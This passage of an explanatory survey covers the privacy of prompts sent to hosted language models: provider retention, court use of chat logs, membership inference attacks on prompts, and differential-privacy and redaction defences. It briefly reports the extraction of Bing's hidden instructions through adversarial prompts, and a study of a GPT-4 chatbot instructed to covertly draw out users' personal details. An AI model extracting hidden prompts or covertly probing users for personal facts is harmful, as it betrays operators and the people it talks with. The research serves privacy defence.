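Zero retention became harder to get for the strongest models in 2026. Anthropic announced in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that from 9 June it would keep all prompts and answers for its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including those from customers with zero-retention agreements. The rule applies even if the customer reaches the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Google logs all traffic to these models on its platform for up to 30 days, and does the same for several OpenAI models, although some model providers can approve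 exemptions. The charity's choice of model may therefore determine whether a copy of Brandt's prompt is kept beyond the day it is sent.

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing looks for misuse across related conversations and sends OpenAI only a narrow safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The text stays on the customer's own systems, or OpenAI stores it under encryption keys the customer controls. Free, Plus, Go and Pro users of ChatGPT cannot get zero retention.

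### What a reader can infer

Brandt states her age and salary outright, but a provider could often guess such details about people who never mention them. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) tested nine language models on 5,814 comments from 520 public Reddit profiles, about 11 per person. The researchers read the profiles and recorded eight kinds of personal detail, along with how certain they were. They then gave the comments to the models and asked for the same details.

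OpenAI's GPT-4 did best, agreeing with the researchers on 85.5% of the 1,066 details of which they were at least fairly certain. With three guesses it reached 95.2%. These are its first-guess scores:

| Sex | Place of birth | Relationship status | Location | Age | Occupation | Education | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 93% | 92% | 86% | 78% | 72% | 68% | 63% |

In one example, someone complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, where such turns are common. The researchers took about 112 hours to label the profiles, and they estimated that a model was 240 times faster, or roughly half an hour.

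The percentages do not measure how well the models would do on a randomly chosen person. Staab and colleagues took the comments from forums where people were likely to reveal personal details, and they scored the models only on details that a human reader had been able to find. They recorded a location for 251 of the 520 profiles, so GPT-4's 86% is a share of those 251, not of all 520. The "correct" answers were the researchers' own judgments, although the researchers, unlike the models, could look things up online and see which forum each comment came from.

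They repeated the test after a commercial Microsoft tool had removed the names, places, ages, dates and amounts of money it detected. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to about 55%. The tool worked best on details people had stated directly, where accuracy across the five kinds of detail tested fell from 85% to 44%. On the hardest cases, accuracy fell only from 69% to 62%. Those percentages fit a drop from nine to eight correct answers out of 13, so they are weak evidence by themselves.

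A dishonest chat service could also ask users questions to learn personal facts. Staab and colleagues instructed a GPT-4 chatbot to make friendly conversation while trying to find out the user's location, age and sex. In 224 simulated conversations, it guessed right 59% of the time. GPT-4 also played the users, as 20 invented people told not to reveal these facts, so real people might reveal more or less.

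GPT-4 is now several generations old, so I expect current models to do at least as well. Two studies from May 2026 examine chat histories instead of public posts. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* compares what models can infer from people's anonymized chats and from the same people's search and video histories. It notes that searches are fragments, while in chats people describe their work problems, relationships and health at length. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* examines how users react to guesses drawn from their own conversations, and notes that such leakage can build up over repeated use. A provider with a year of Brandt's chats has far more text to draw inferences from than 11 comments.

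*Trust No Bot* (2024) found deeply personal disclosures in WildChat, a published collection of real conversations with chatbots, even though users did not have to create an account or enter any personal information. The researchers reported the sensitive examples to the collection's maintainers before publishing the paper. They also argue that existing tools for detecting personal information are too limited, because a conversation can be about something sensitive without containing a name or a number.

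None of this shows that the providers build hidden profiles. Some inference is an advertised feature. If its memory setting is on, Google's Gemini can use past chats, including sensitive details in them, to generate "personalised insights". Google says it does not use Gemini chats to choose ads. OpenAI says it does not share chats with advertisers, but that alone would not stop it from using them to choose ads.

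### How stored chats have reached other people

The New York Times and other plaintiffs are suing OpenAI, and in 2025 a US court ordered the company to preserve chats it would normally have deleted. OpenAI says in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) that the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, as well as API customers without a zero-retention agreement. If Brandt had deleted her chat that summer, OpenAI would have had to keep it. The duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025. A month later, OpenAI was still holding some data from April to September, under restricted access, and said it would not hand it over "at this time".

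In November 2025, on a separate request, the court also ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million existing ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. A district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The Reddit experiment suggests that a determined reader could still learn a good deal about the users from such conversations.

A court can also demand records from the user. In February 2026, a federal court in New York ordered Bradley Heppner, who faced securities fraud charges, to hand over notes for his legal defence that he had drafted with Claude, as Arshad reports in *What You Tell Your AI Could End Up In Court* (2026). Neither zero retention nor DP rewriting addresses such an order, because the user may still have the original text and the finished document.

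The Washington Post found chatbot conversations cited in 12 public court cases over two years, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026). The true number is probably higher, since much evidence never becomes public. In one case, a teenager known as R.K.C. sued four social media companies over addiction and harm to his mental health, and the companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history. In one message, he had asked about his father's remark on a possible settlement. A partner at his law firm said the messages did not affect the outcome.

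In another case, OpenAI itself contacted the FBI about Darren Zhou, a Florida user who had repeatedly described plans to harm an ex-girlfriend. He later pleaded guilty and received eight years of probation. TechSpot also reports that OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to governments and police in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. That is still very few for a service as large as ChatGPT.

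Two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI in September 2026, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. They allege that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without the users' consent, and that OpenAI misled people about how private their chats are. OpenAI's help article does tell users that outside service providers may see their content, so the dispute may be about how much those providers see and whether a help article is enough notice.

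Chats can also change hands when a company fails. In November 2026, the chat logs of 20 million users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, became part of a bankruptcy sale, according to *AI Weekly* from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at EPIC, said that bankruptcy lets a company out of its privacy obligations free of charge. Users may have told the service things they would tell nobody else, and they had no say in who might buy the logs.

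### The case for keeping the text

Providers' first legal defense is that users consented. Another ChatGPT user is suing OpenAI for allegedly disclosing her queries to Meta and Google. In August 2026, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that she had accepted terms stating that prompts may go to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). Providers also offer opt-outs, temporary chats and deletion, which give real choices to users who read the settings. But people who accept the terms may not expect what follows, and few would guess that a thumbs-down can preserve a conversation for years.

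Google adds that it has a legitimate interest in improving its products, and that reviewers help by marking poor answers and writing better ones. This is a reason to study some chats, but it does not show that Google needs Brandt's in particular. The opt-outs suggest that the services can do without any one person's chats.

The security argument is stronger. Anthropic describes an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. Each may look harmless alone, so a provider that deletes each prompt immediately could miss the pattern. Anthropic also mentions espionage and extortion campaigns that only become visible across many requests. OpenAI agrees that it needs context over time. The Zhou case shows that monitoring can also protect a particular person.

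The two companies disagree about whether the provider must hold the text to do this. Anthropic says that 30-day retention is essential for its most capable models, and said in a published risk report that it expected the decision to be unpopular with customers. By default, its staff cannot read these business customers' retained conversations. Approved reviewers can open them in limited circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. OpenAI's system is meant to detect the same patterns without exposing the text to OpenAI. If it works as well as Anthropic's approach, there is less reason to keep a readable central copy, but only for the businesses that can use OpenAI's system.

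The companies have less choice when the law requires them to keep data. All three reserve the right to do so, and no provider can promise to ignore a valid court order. OpenAI fought the preservation order but had to obey it while it was in force.

### What a contract can prevent

A contract can forbid training and set a date for deletion. The preservation order did not affect customers with zero-retention agreements because OpenAI had not stored their prompts. Text that a provider never kept also cannot be sold in a later bankruptcy or stolen from the archive.

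The customer still has to trust the provider to keep its promises, and the terms can change. OpenAI may withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models after written notice. In cases of severe risk, it may then keep content that its classifiers have flagged and let people read it. After Anthropic's change in June 2026, zero-retention customers had to accept a copy being kept for 30 days or do without the covered models.

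A contract also can't stop an intruder or a dishonest employee from copying Brandt's letter while the server is processing it, whatever the deletion date. Sealed hardware is meant to protect data during processing with a technical barrier instead of a promise, so that even the operator can't read it.

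## What soft and hard prompts reveal about the data behind them, 2023 to 2026

The housing charity's own prompt creates a risk for people other than Brandt. It may draw on letters from earlier clients, who may not know the charity still uses those letters.

If the charity pastes three of those letters into a hard prompt, the provider receives their full text each time anyone uses the service. Other users may also be able to extract the letters. *DP-OPT* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) mentions that someone extracted the private instructions behind Microsoft's Bing chatbot just by sending it adversarial prompts, which are messages worded to make a model break its rules.

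The provider can't read the charity's letters in a soft prompt, but may still be able to work out which ones the charity used. Tuning the soft prompt also requires the model and the letters to be on the same machine. For a hosted model, that usually means uploading the letters, which gives the provider the originals anyway. *Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Soft Prompt Transfer for LLMs* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) names NVIDIA's NeMo service as an example.

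### Testing whether a text is in a hard prompt

Duan, Dziedzic and colleagues carried out the first membership inference attack on prompts in *Flocks of Stochastic Parrots* (2023). The attacker can use the prompted model but cannot read the prompt. For instance, a landlord who has kept a tenant's letter might want to know whether she was a client of the charity.

The attack works on prompts for sorting texts into categories. Such a prompt contains an instruction and one or more examples with their correct labels, such as "The movie was great." with the label "positive". It has four steps:

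1. The attacker collects candidate texts and their correct labels.
2. They send each text to the prompted model as if it were a new text to classify.
3. The model returns a probability for each label, and the attacker notes the probability of the correct one.
4. They guess that the texts with the highest values were in the prompt.

This works because the model is more confident about a text when the prompt already contains the answer. Duan and colleagues tried it on Babbage, a small version of GPT-3, using 100 prompts for sorting encyclopedia extracts by topic. Each prompt held one example, and the attacker had to pick it out from 50 other extracts. They measured success by the AUC, which here is the chance that a text from the prompt scores higher than a text from outside it. The average AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.5 for guessing, so about 8 of the 50 other extracts scored higher than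 the real one on average.

The same group tested GPT-2 with four-example prompts in *On the Privacy Risk of In-context Learning* (Duan, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2024). The attack's AUC was 0.72 for film-review sentences. The attacker could find 14% of the prompts' examples while wrongly flagging only one in 1,000 other texts, compared with 0.2% for models fine-tuned on the same kind of data to the same accuracy. The prompts probably leaked more because each relied on four examples, while fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights instead of adding a prompt, spreads the influence over thousands.

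At equal accuracy, the smaller of two GPT-2 models leaked more than the larger one. Today's much larger models may therefore leak less in this way, but two sizes of a model from 2019 are weak evidence. The attack also needs the label probabilities, and a service that returns only a finished letter does not provide them.

As a defence, Duan and colleagues combined the answers from many prompts, each containing different examples, by averaging or majority vote. The attack then did little better than guessing. But this defence needs one model run per prompt for every request, gives no DP guarantee, and still lets the provider read all the examples.

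### Testing whether a record shaped a trained prompt

For soft prompts, Wang and colleagues used a likelihood ratio attack. The attacker trains several "shadow" prompts on similar data, some with the target record and some without it, and measures how confident the model is about that record with each prompt. The attacker then checks which group the real prompt resembles. With eight shadow models, the attack's AUC was 0.561 for soft prompts trained on film-review sentences with RoBERTa. When the researchers trained the prompts with DP at $\varepsilon = 8$, the AUC fell to 0.526.

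Here $\varepsilon$ has its original meaning from DP for databases, where it limits how much the finished prompt can reveal about any one training record. At $\varepsilon = 8$, seeing the prompt can still change the odds that a given record was in the training data by a factor of up to $e^8$, or about 3,000, apart from a small failure probability δ. If one client wrote five of the letters, the limit for that client can weaken to $\varepsilon = 40$.

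Wu, Wen and colleagues (2023) found far more leakage from visual prompts in *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Prompts in Visual Prompt Learning*. A visual prompt is a trained frame of pixels that the user adds to each picture before an image model classifies it. On a set of face photos sorted by age group, the attack was 93% accurate at determining whether a photo had been in the training set, compared with 50% for guessing.

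Wu and colleagues also used prompts to infer facts about the training set as a whole, which is called property inference. They trained 2,000 prompts on sets whose make-up they knew, then trained a classifier to identify the make-up from the prompt alone. The classifier always distinguished prompts trained on 500 pictures from those trained on 2,000. It was right at least 80% of the time when identifying whether 30% or 70% of the people in the set were men, and 90% of the time when there were five possible percentages. A charity's prompt might similarly reveal how many clients the charity has, or what share of them are women.

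These are the main membership results:

| Type of prompt | Records behind the prompt | Result of the attack | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard prompt, GPT-3 Babbage | 1 | AUC 0.84 | 0.5 |
| Hard prompt, GPT-2 | 4 | AUC 0.72 | 0.5 |
| Soft prompt, RoBERTa | Drawn from about 67,000 sentences | AUC 0.56 | 0.5 |
| Visual prompt, face photos | 2,000 | 93% accuracy | 50% |

Neither the difference between AUC and accuracy nor the size of the trained prompts can explain a gap this large. The prompts are close in size, with 76,800 numbers in a soft prompt of 100 vectors for RoBERTa and 69,840 in the visual prompt.

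The best explanation is overfitting, which means a model does much better on its training examples than on new ones. Training the visual prompts took 1,000 passes through the same 2,000 pictures. Across their experiments, Wu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between overfitting and the attack's success. On photos of everyday things such as cars, increasing the training set from 2,000 to 5,000 pictures cut the attack's accuracy from 87% to 64%. A single sentence among tens of thousands has much less influence on a soft prompt. Eight shadow models is also a small number, and a more thorough attack might do better.

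The 0.561 figure should therefore not reassure the charity much. If the charity tuned a soft prompt with many passes over a few hundred letters, its situation would be closer to that of the visual prompts.

Wu and colleagues added random noise to finished prompts. A moderate amount stopped membership inference on the everyday photos and left the prompt somewhat useful. But an attacker who knew about the noise could still infer the size of the training set, even when there was so much noise that the prompt no longer worked. Standard DP would not guarantee hiding facts about the whole set either, because a fact such as the proportion of men in a large set hardly depends on any one record.

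### Protecting the examples from users of the prompt

PromptDPSGD, which Duan and colleagues proposed in 2023, trains a soft prompt with DP. For each training example, the software calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to change the prompt so that the model does better on that example. It clips every gradient $g_i$ to a maximum length $c$, adds Gaussian noise to the sum and divides by the number of examples in the batch, $B$:

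$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{B}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{c}{\|g_i\|_2}\right)+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2c^2I)\right].$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. One letter can shift the sum by at most $c$, so noise proportional to $c$ can hide that letter's effect. The software changes the prompt slightly in the direction of $\tilde g$, leaving the language model unchanged, and repeats with another batch.

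With RoBERTa at $\varepsilon = 8$, DP lowered the soft prompt's accuracy from 95.6% to 92.3% in classifying film-review sentences, and from 82.5% to 75.2% on the harder task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. DP reduced performance more when there was less data. For example, Wu and colleagues could not get a useful visual prompt from this kind of training even at $\varepsilon = 20$.

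Hosted models rarely let customers calculate gradients, so Duan and colleagues also designed PromptPATE, which needs only the model's answers. They made 200 hard prompts, each with a different private example, and had the model label the same public texts using each prompt. For each text, the software counts the labels as votes, skips the text if there is too little agreement, adds noise to the counts and keeps the label with the highest noisy count. It then tries each labelled text as the example in a new prompt and keeps the one that works best on the others. The final prompt therefore contains a public text and a label from the noisy vote, but no private text.

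Each private example affects only one of the 200 votes. When nearly all the votes are the same, removing one hardly affects the result, so the privacy loss is small. With encyclopedia extracts as the public texts, the final prompt reached 80.3% accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.19$, compared with 44.2% for an instruction alone and 85.6% for the best private example. With news articles as the public texts, accuracy was 74.6%.

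This budget is far smaller than any that produced readable text in DP rewriting, but the guarantee protects the examples only from people who use or read the final prompt. The 200 original prompts run on the hosted model, so the provider sees every private example. Both Hong and colleagues and Wang and colleagues object to this. PromptDPSGD has the same problem if the provider does the training. The vote also needs a fixed list of labels, so it works for sorting letters but not for writing them.

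### Keeping the examples from the provider

In Hong and colleagues' method, DP-OPT, a model on the charity's own computer writes a hard prompt. A model doing this can copy text from the examples into the prompt. An earlier tool without DP wrote an instruction for film reviews that contained three training snippets, unchanged except for capitalization, including "Buy the movie milk when the TV cow is free".

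To prevent this, DP-OPT divides a random batch of private examples into separate groups and shows the local model each group with the instruction written so far. The model proposes a next token for each group, and a DP mechanism picks one of the ten most popular proposals. A client's name would probably come up in only one group and not be picked, while a phrase that suits most letters could be. If no token is clearly ahead, DP-OPT tries another batch, and it stops writing if that fails too. It repeats this process to get several prompts, then uses the exponential mechanism to choose one that does well on a separate set of private examples.

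The local model was Vicuna-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and the hosted one was OpenAI's DaVinci-003. At $\varepsilon = 8$, average accuracy on four classification tasks was 81.4%, compared with 76.3% for a plain instruction and 82.9% for a prompt with private examples pasted in. Most of the gain over the plain instruction came from one task, sorting questions by type, where accuracy rose from 51.8% to 68.7%. On the other three tasks, accuracy changed by −0.2 to 2.5 percentage points. In a printed example at $\varepsilon = 2$, the method added nothing to the starting instruction.

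Wang and colleagues criticize DP-OPT because words and phrases from the training data still appear in its prompts. At $\varepsilon = 8$, one prompt contained "the movie was a disaster", while the training set has "the movie is a disaster". This is weak evidence of a leak, because many reviews have similar phrases and, under DP, a prompt can still reflect what many records share. However, a budget of 8 does not rule out a leak.

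Wang and colleagues' own method, POST, keeps the letters on the charity's computer and sends a soft prompt instead. The provider first trains a small model to imitate its large one and gives it to the charity. In the main tests with Llama 2, the small model had 2 layers instead of 32. The charity tunes a soft prompt on the small model, using PromptDPSGD if it wants a formal privacy guarantee, and sends the prompt to the provider.

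A soft prompt works badly on models other than the one it was trained on, so the provider has to adapt the charity's prompt to the large model using public texts. The provider adjusts the prompt until the large model's answers resemble those the small model gives with the original prompt. Copying those answers alone would work badly when the small model is often wrong, so the provider also tries to make the adapted prompt change the large model's answers in the same way as the original changed the small model's.

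On film-review sentences, Llama 2's accuracy was 78.7% without a soft prompt. The soft prompt that the charity would tune, at $\varepsilon = 8$, gave 71.0% on the small model and 53.6% when the researchers moved it unchanged to the large model. After adaptation, accuracy was 89.9%, almost the same as without DP (90.0%). But accuracy depends on which public texts are used. On another task, it was 80.2% with one public dataset and 68.9% with another, and a provider without the private data cannot easily tell which is better.

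In the same tests, DP-OPT reached only 72.6% on the film-review sentences, but it used GPT-2 as its local model. Hong and colleagues had used the much stronger Vicuna-7B, so the comparison mainly shows that POST can work with a weaker local model. POST also requires more from the provider, which must supply the small model and accept soft prompts.

### Scrambling the text before tuning

With RAPT, introduced in *Privacy-Preserving Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Large Language Model Services* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2023), the provider does the tuning but receives only scrambled text. The user's software scrambles the text with calibrated multivariate perturbations, the word-replacement method from 2019. It changes only selected parts of speech and replaces nouns with nouns and verbs with verbs, so the sentence keeps its grammar.

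Soft prompts tuned on scrambled text perform poorly, so RAPT adds a second training task. The user puts the same 40 random words, such as "refrigerator" and "beijing", in front of every text and scrambles them along with the rest. During tuning, the model learns to recover the original 40 words alongside its main task, which helps it handle the scrambling. The provider can know the right answers because the random words are not secret.

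These accuracies are for film-review sentences, using BERT, a small language model, with prefix tuning. Prefix tuning adds trained vectors at every layer of the model. Without scrambling, accuracy was about 91%.

| Words replaced | Ordinary word replacement | Same part of speech | With the 40-word exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 50% | 58% | 59% |
| 45% | 61% | 77% | 79% |
| 5% | 72% | 85% | 85% |

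Most of the improvement comes from the restriction on parts of speech. In their privacy tests, Li and colleagues protected only nouns, verbs, pronouns and prepositions. If they did the same here, adjectives such as "boring" stayed in place, which would help a sentiment classifier a good deal. Their simulated attacks succeeded about as rarely as they did against ordinary word replacement. But this restriction could leave the adjective "depressed" in a letter, along with the numbers giving Brandt's age and salary.

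### Federated prompt tuning

Several housing charities might want to train one soft prompt together without showing anyone their letters. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to do this in *FedPrompt*. A server sends the current soft prompt to each participant, or client, which tunes it on its own data and returns the new version. The server averages these versions, giving more weight to clients with more data, and starts another round. In a test with ten clients, this took about 0.01% as much communication as fine-tuning the whole model in the same way, and accuracy was about 1% lower.

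The letters stay with the charities, but an honest-but-curious server can analyze how each charity changed the prompt. With local DP, each client clips its gradients and adds noise before uploading, so the server receives only noisy updates. The noise affects every number in the upload, so a large prompt is harder to protect. FedSEPT, from *Towards Privacy-Preserving Federated Prompt Tuning under Data Heterogeneity* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2026), reduces the upload from 8,192 numbers to 1,024 and keeps another part of the prompt on the client's device.

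FedSEPT tested two attacks on pet photos. In one, the server tries to rebuild a client's photos by adjusting random pixels until training on them would produce the update the client sent. Without DP, 15 of 16 rebuilt images matched the original's category, compared with none at $\varepsilon = 1$. The rebuilt images were poor copies even without DP, so the attack mainly revealed the subject of each photo.

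The other attack was membership inference. At every budget tested, an attacker who saw only the updates did no better than chance. An attacker who could also query a client's finished model had an AUC of 0.947 without DP and between 0.552 and 0.579 at budgets of 0.25 to 1. The theorem does not guarantee this drop in AUC, because it covers only the uploads. The part of the prompt that stays on the device has no noise and still affects the model's answers.

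This form of local DP again protects one training example at a time, so it does not hide what a charity's letters have in common. Each charity must also run the whole language model on its own machines during training, which rules out models whose owners do not release them.

### The next message

These methods protect letters the charity already has. When Brandt types her own message, the charity's software adds the protected prompt and sends both to the hosted model. The provider reads her name, salary and prescription, whatever $\varepsilon$ the charity used to protect its earlier clients' letters. Wang and colleagues state that protecting these queries is outside POST's scope, and PromptDPSGD, PromptPATE and DP-OPT do not protect them either.

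RAPT scrambles new messages before they leave the user's device, but it uses the same word replacement as in training, which can easily turn "two more weeks" into something else. Charities that have trained a prompt together can run the model on their own machines and send no messages, but then they no longer need a hosted model.

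## Protecting a live prompt and still getting an answer, 2023 to 2026

Unlike a rewritten dataset, a live prompt needs a reply that fits the original text. Brandt's device still has that text, so it can undo its changes when the reply arrives or repair the reply with a small model of its own.

### Redaction with placeholders

Redaction makes it easiest to restore the original details in the model's answer. Software on the device finds the name in "My name is Nadia Brandt", sends "My name is PERSON_1" instead, and stores the name that the placeholder stands for. The hosted model writes a letter from PERSON_1, and the device puts "Nadia Brandt" back in.

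In *LLM-Redactor*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) built a tool that works this way. It replaces a value with the same placeholder each time it appears, so the hosted model can link sentences about the same person. It keeps the list of originals in memory rather than on disk, where someone might find it. If the program crashes, it loses the list and can no longer put the original values back into the reply.

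The software protects only what it recognizes. Email addresses have a fixed format, so a simple pattern finds them, while names need a trained detector. In tests on invented documents, the tool left 12% of people's names and 26% of organizations' names in the text. It missed 80% of employee numbers at first, and none after the researchers added a pattern for them. A detector would probably find Brandt's name and might find her age and salary, but it would leave "antidepressant" and "behind on my rent", because neither is a name or a number.

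A local language model can search for sensitive passages more flexibly. *Privacy Preserving Prompt Engineering* (2024) describes PP-TS, a framework in which a local model removes identifying details, a hosted model handles the request, and a final step restores the details. Hide and Seek, which Batan Arachchige and colleagues summarize, uses one model to hide the details and another to restore them.

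Mao and Zhao (*LLMs as Linguistic Chameleons*, 2026) replace the whole subject of the text and keep only its structure. In their example, "the thief robs the bank" becomes "the waiter wipes the table", and the device keeps a dictionary that links each original word to its replacement. Brandt's prompt might go out as a student's request for two more weeks to finish an essay. The reply could then lack something useful, such as an offer to pay the landlord in instalments, because a letter to a teacher would not include one. Mao and Zhao's analysis supports the swap only for tasks that depend little on the meaning of the words.

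### Removing what a model can still infer

Staab and colleagues found that after a commercial tool had redacted Reddit comments, GPT-4 could still guess more than half of the writers' locations. They later used this kind of guessing in a defence called adversarial anonymization. One model, the adversary, reads the text, guesses personal details about the writer and explains which passages led to each guess. A second model rewrites those passages, and the adversary tries again.

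In the comment that gave away Melbourne, the second model might change "hook turn" to "awkward turn". In Brandt's prompt, it might replace the sentence about the antidepressant with "I have had a difficult month". The letter would lose little, because the landlord doesn't need to know about the prescription. But if Brandt had asked whether she could drink alcohol with her medicine, the same change would make the question impossible to answer.

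Both models should run on her device, since any company that hosts them would receive the original. If the adversary finds nothing, that shows only that one model with one set of instructions failed. A stronger model, or a provider that has a year of her chats, might succeed. Neither this method nor redaction has a DP guarantee.

### InferDPT: repairing the reply

Tong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *InferDPT*, combined DP word replacement with a local repair step. They divide a prompt into an instruction, which the device sends unchanged, and a document, which it protects:

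1. The device replaces each token of the document with a similar one, chosen at random by a DP mechanism.
2. The hosted model follows the instruction using the altered document.
3. A small model on the device reads the original document and the hosted model's reply. It writes a new version that fits the original and borrows whatever it can from the reply.

For the first step, the device can use SanText+, CusText+ or a new mechanism called RANTEXT. RANTEXT uses Laplace noise to set the length of each token's candidate list, then draws a replacement from that list. The list is usually shorter than SanText+'s and longer than CusText+'s. RANTEXT's ε applies to words within such a list, so its guarantee is narrower than that of ordinary local DP, which covers the whole vocabulary.

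In one test, the task was to continue the sentence "Sam lives in downtown Boston". These are the altered sentences and GPT-4's continuations:

| ε per token | What GPT-4 received | How GPT-4 continued |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | Sam lives in downtown Boston | and he enjoys walking through the historic streets. |
| 2 | Lin living at city Barcelona | and she loves exploring local cafes and beaches. |
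| 6 | Mary lived in town Broadway | and she enjoys watching shows at the theater. |
| 10 | Ben lives at urban Boston | and he enjoys exploring the historic landmarks. |

The local model has to replace the beaches of Barcelona with something Sam could do in Boston. Tong and colleagues report that at $\varepsilon = 3$, with a 3.89 GB local model, the final text was about as good as GPT-4's on three measures.

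Continuing a story is an easy test, though, because many continuations are acceptable. Later researchers tried InferDPT on questions with right and wrong answers. In *SharedRequest*, GPT-4o scored 0.90 on business questions without protection and 0.71 with a version of InferDPT at $\varepsilon = 1$, although this version drew its replacements from a short list of plausible alternatives. *Ask in the Crowd* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested its own adaptation of InferDPT on 500 real questions to chatbots, and accuracy fell from 73% to 37% at $\varepsilon = 3$. If the alterations change what a question is about, the reply contains nothing the local model can use.

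InferDPT would suit Brandt better than most DP methods. She could use her last sentence as the instruction, so the hosted model would receive her request for a letter asking her landlord for two weeks. The local model would then correct the name and the reasons. But a local model that can do this reliably could probably write such a short letter alone. The design makes more sense for tasks too hard for the local model, but altering the document does more damage in those tasks.

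### Prεεmpt: encrypted names and noisy numbers

*Prϵϵmpt* (Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues, 2025) leaves most of the prompt unchanged and treats names differently from quantities. The system, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, first uses a detector to mark sensitive tokens and label their types, such as name, age or salary.

The hosted model usually needs names, card numbers and phone numbers only to have the right format. Prεεmpt replaces them using format-preserving encryption, which turns a 16-digit card number into another 16-digit number. The secret key selects a permutation of all values in the required format, so each value has exactly one substitute and anyone with the key can recover the original. Unlike redaction, this requires no stored list of originals.

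Ages and salaries can affect the answer, so random substitutes would be harmful. Prεεmpt adds metric-DP noise to them, which keeps them near their true values. This is how it might treat Brandt's prompt, with invented substitutes:

| In the prompt | What the provider reads | In the finished letter |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia Brandt | Clara Jensen | Nadia Brandt |
| 34 | 36 | 36, if the letter mentions it |
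| 80,000 | 77,000 | 77,000, if the letter mentions it |
| an antidepressant | an antidepressant | As the model wrote it |
| behind on my rent | behind on my rent | As the model wrote it |
| two more weeks | two more weeks | two more weeks |

The device decrypts the name but does not correct the numbers, because it keeps no record of the noise. Brandt gets a usable letter, which few other DP methods could give her. The tradeoff is that the provider still learns that someone earning about 77,000 takes an antidepressant and owes rent. If she is logged in, the provider may also get her name from her account.

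Roy Chowdhury and colleagues define privacy through a game. An adversary picks two prompts, receives the protected version of one and guesses which it was. The two prompts must be identical apart from the marked tokens, so the guarantee does not apply to the antidepressant at all. The adversary's advantage is

$$2\Pr[\text{correct guess}]-1,$$

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for certainty. In their conference slides, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues give an upper limit of $e^{l\varepsilon}$ plus a negligible term for the encryption, where $l$ is the distance between the sensitive values. This is never below 1, so as printed it limits nothing. The definition of metric DP gives a useful limit for a single number,

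$$\frac{e^{l\varepsilon}-1}{e^{l\varepsilon}+1}.$$

With the same scale and ε as in the earlier salary example, the advantage in telling 80,000 from 85,000 is at most 0.24, which is equivalent to the 62% ceiling given there. This bound holds for only one message, because sending the same salary repeatedly with fresh noise reveals more each time.

According to the slides, a detector's mistakes affect utility but not the soundness of the protection. This is true of the theorem, which assumes a perfect detector. In practice, if the detector misses Brandt's name, the provider reads it. On the test texts, the best detector found names without error in three languages.

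The experiments used tasks that tolerate the changes. In translation from English to German, GPT-4o's BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations on a scale from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.287 to 0.278 for sentences with names. In a test of finding facts in documents, every answer was correct with format-preserving encryption, compared with 77% when random strings replaced the values and 71% with ordinary encryption. Calculations lost more accuracy, and in conversations about financial reports the typical answer was off by 7.8% at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and 2.4% at $\varepsilon = 2$.

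In the comparison example on Roy Chowdhury and colleagues' poster, Adam earns 80,000 and Bob 60,000. The hosted model receives 82,744 and 58,634 under other names and correctly picks the first person as the higher earner. If Bob earned 79,000, the noise could easily reverse the order, and the device would put the real names back into a wrong answer. Encrypting related words separately can also cause errors, for example by moving Paris to another country. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with protecting information that only the whole context reveals.

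### DP-GTR: combining several paraphrases

Prεεmpt relies on a list of sensitive types. Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *DP-GTR*, try to discover the sensitive words from the way a model paraphrases the prompt:

1. A model writes ten paraphrases with DP sampling, as in DP-Prompt.
2. The software counts the words in all ten, ignoring stopwords, and lists the ten most frequent. It also picks the most fluent paraphrase, the one with the lowest perplexity.
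3. A model receives that paraphrase and writes a new question based on it, with an instruction to avoid the listed words. The hosted model then answers this question.

The idea is that a word that keeps reappearing despite the random sampling must be hard to hide, but Li and colleagues recognize that it may also be essential to the meaning. The counts cannot distinguish between these explanations. Most paraphrases of Brandt's prompt would probably include "landlord", "rent" and "weeks", along with "antidepressant". A prompt without any of these words would be more private, but it could hardly ask a landlord for two more weeks. DP-GTR also cannot convert the answer to fit her original prompt, so she would receive an answer to the new one.

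Steps 2 and 3 use only the paraphrases, so they count as post-processing and add nothing to the privacy budget. A variant chooses the words with another DP step, which has a small budget. Generating the paraphrases requires a much larger one. With a Llama model of 8 billion parameters, the budget per token ranged from 12.9 at the highest temperature to 194 at the lowest. Ten paraphrases of 40 tokens therefore have a total ε of at least 5,160, ten times that of a single paraphrase. At this level the guarantee is meaningless, and any real protection comes from leaving out the frequent words.

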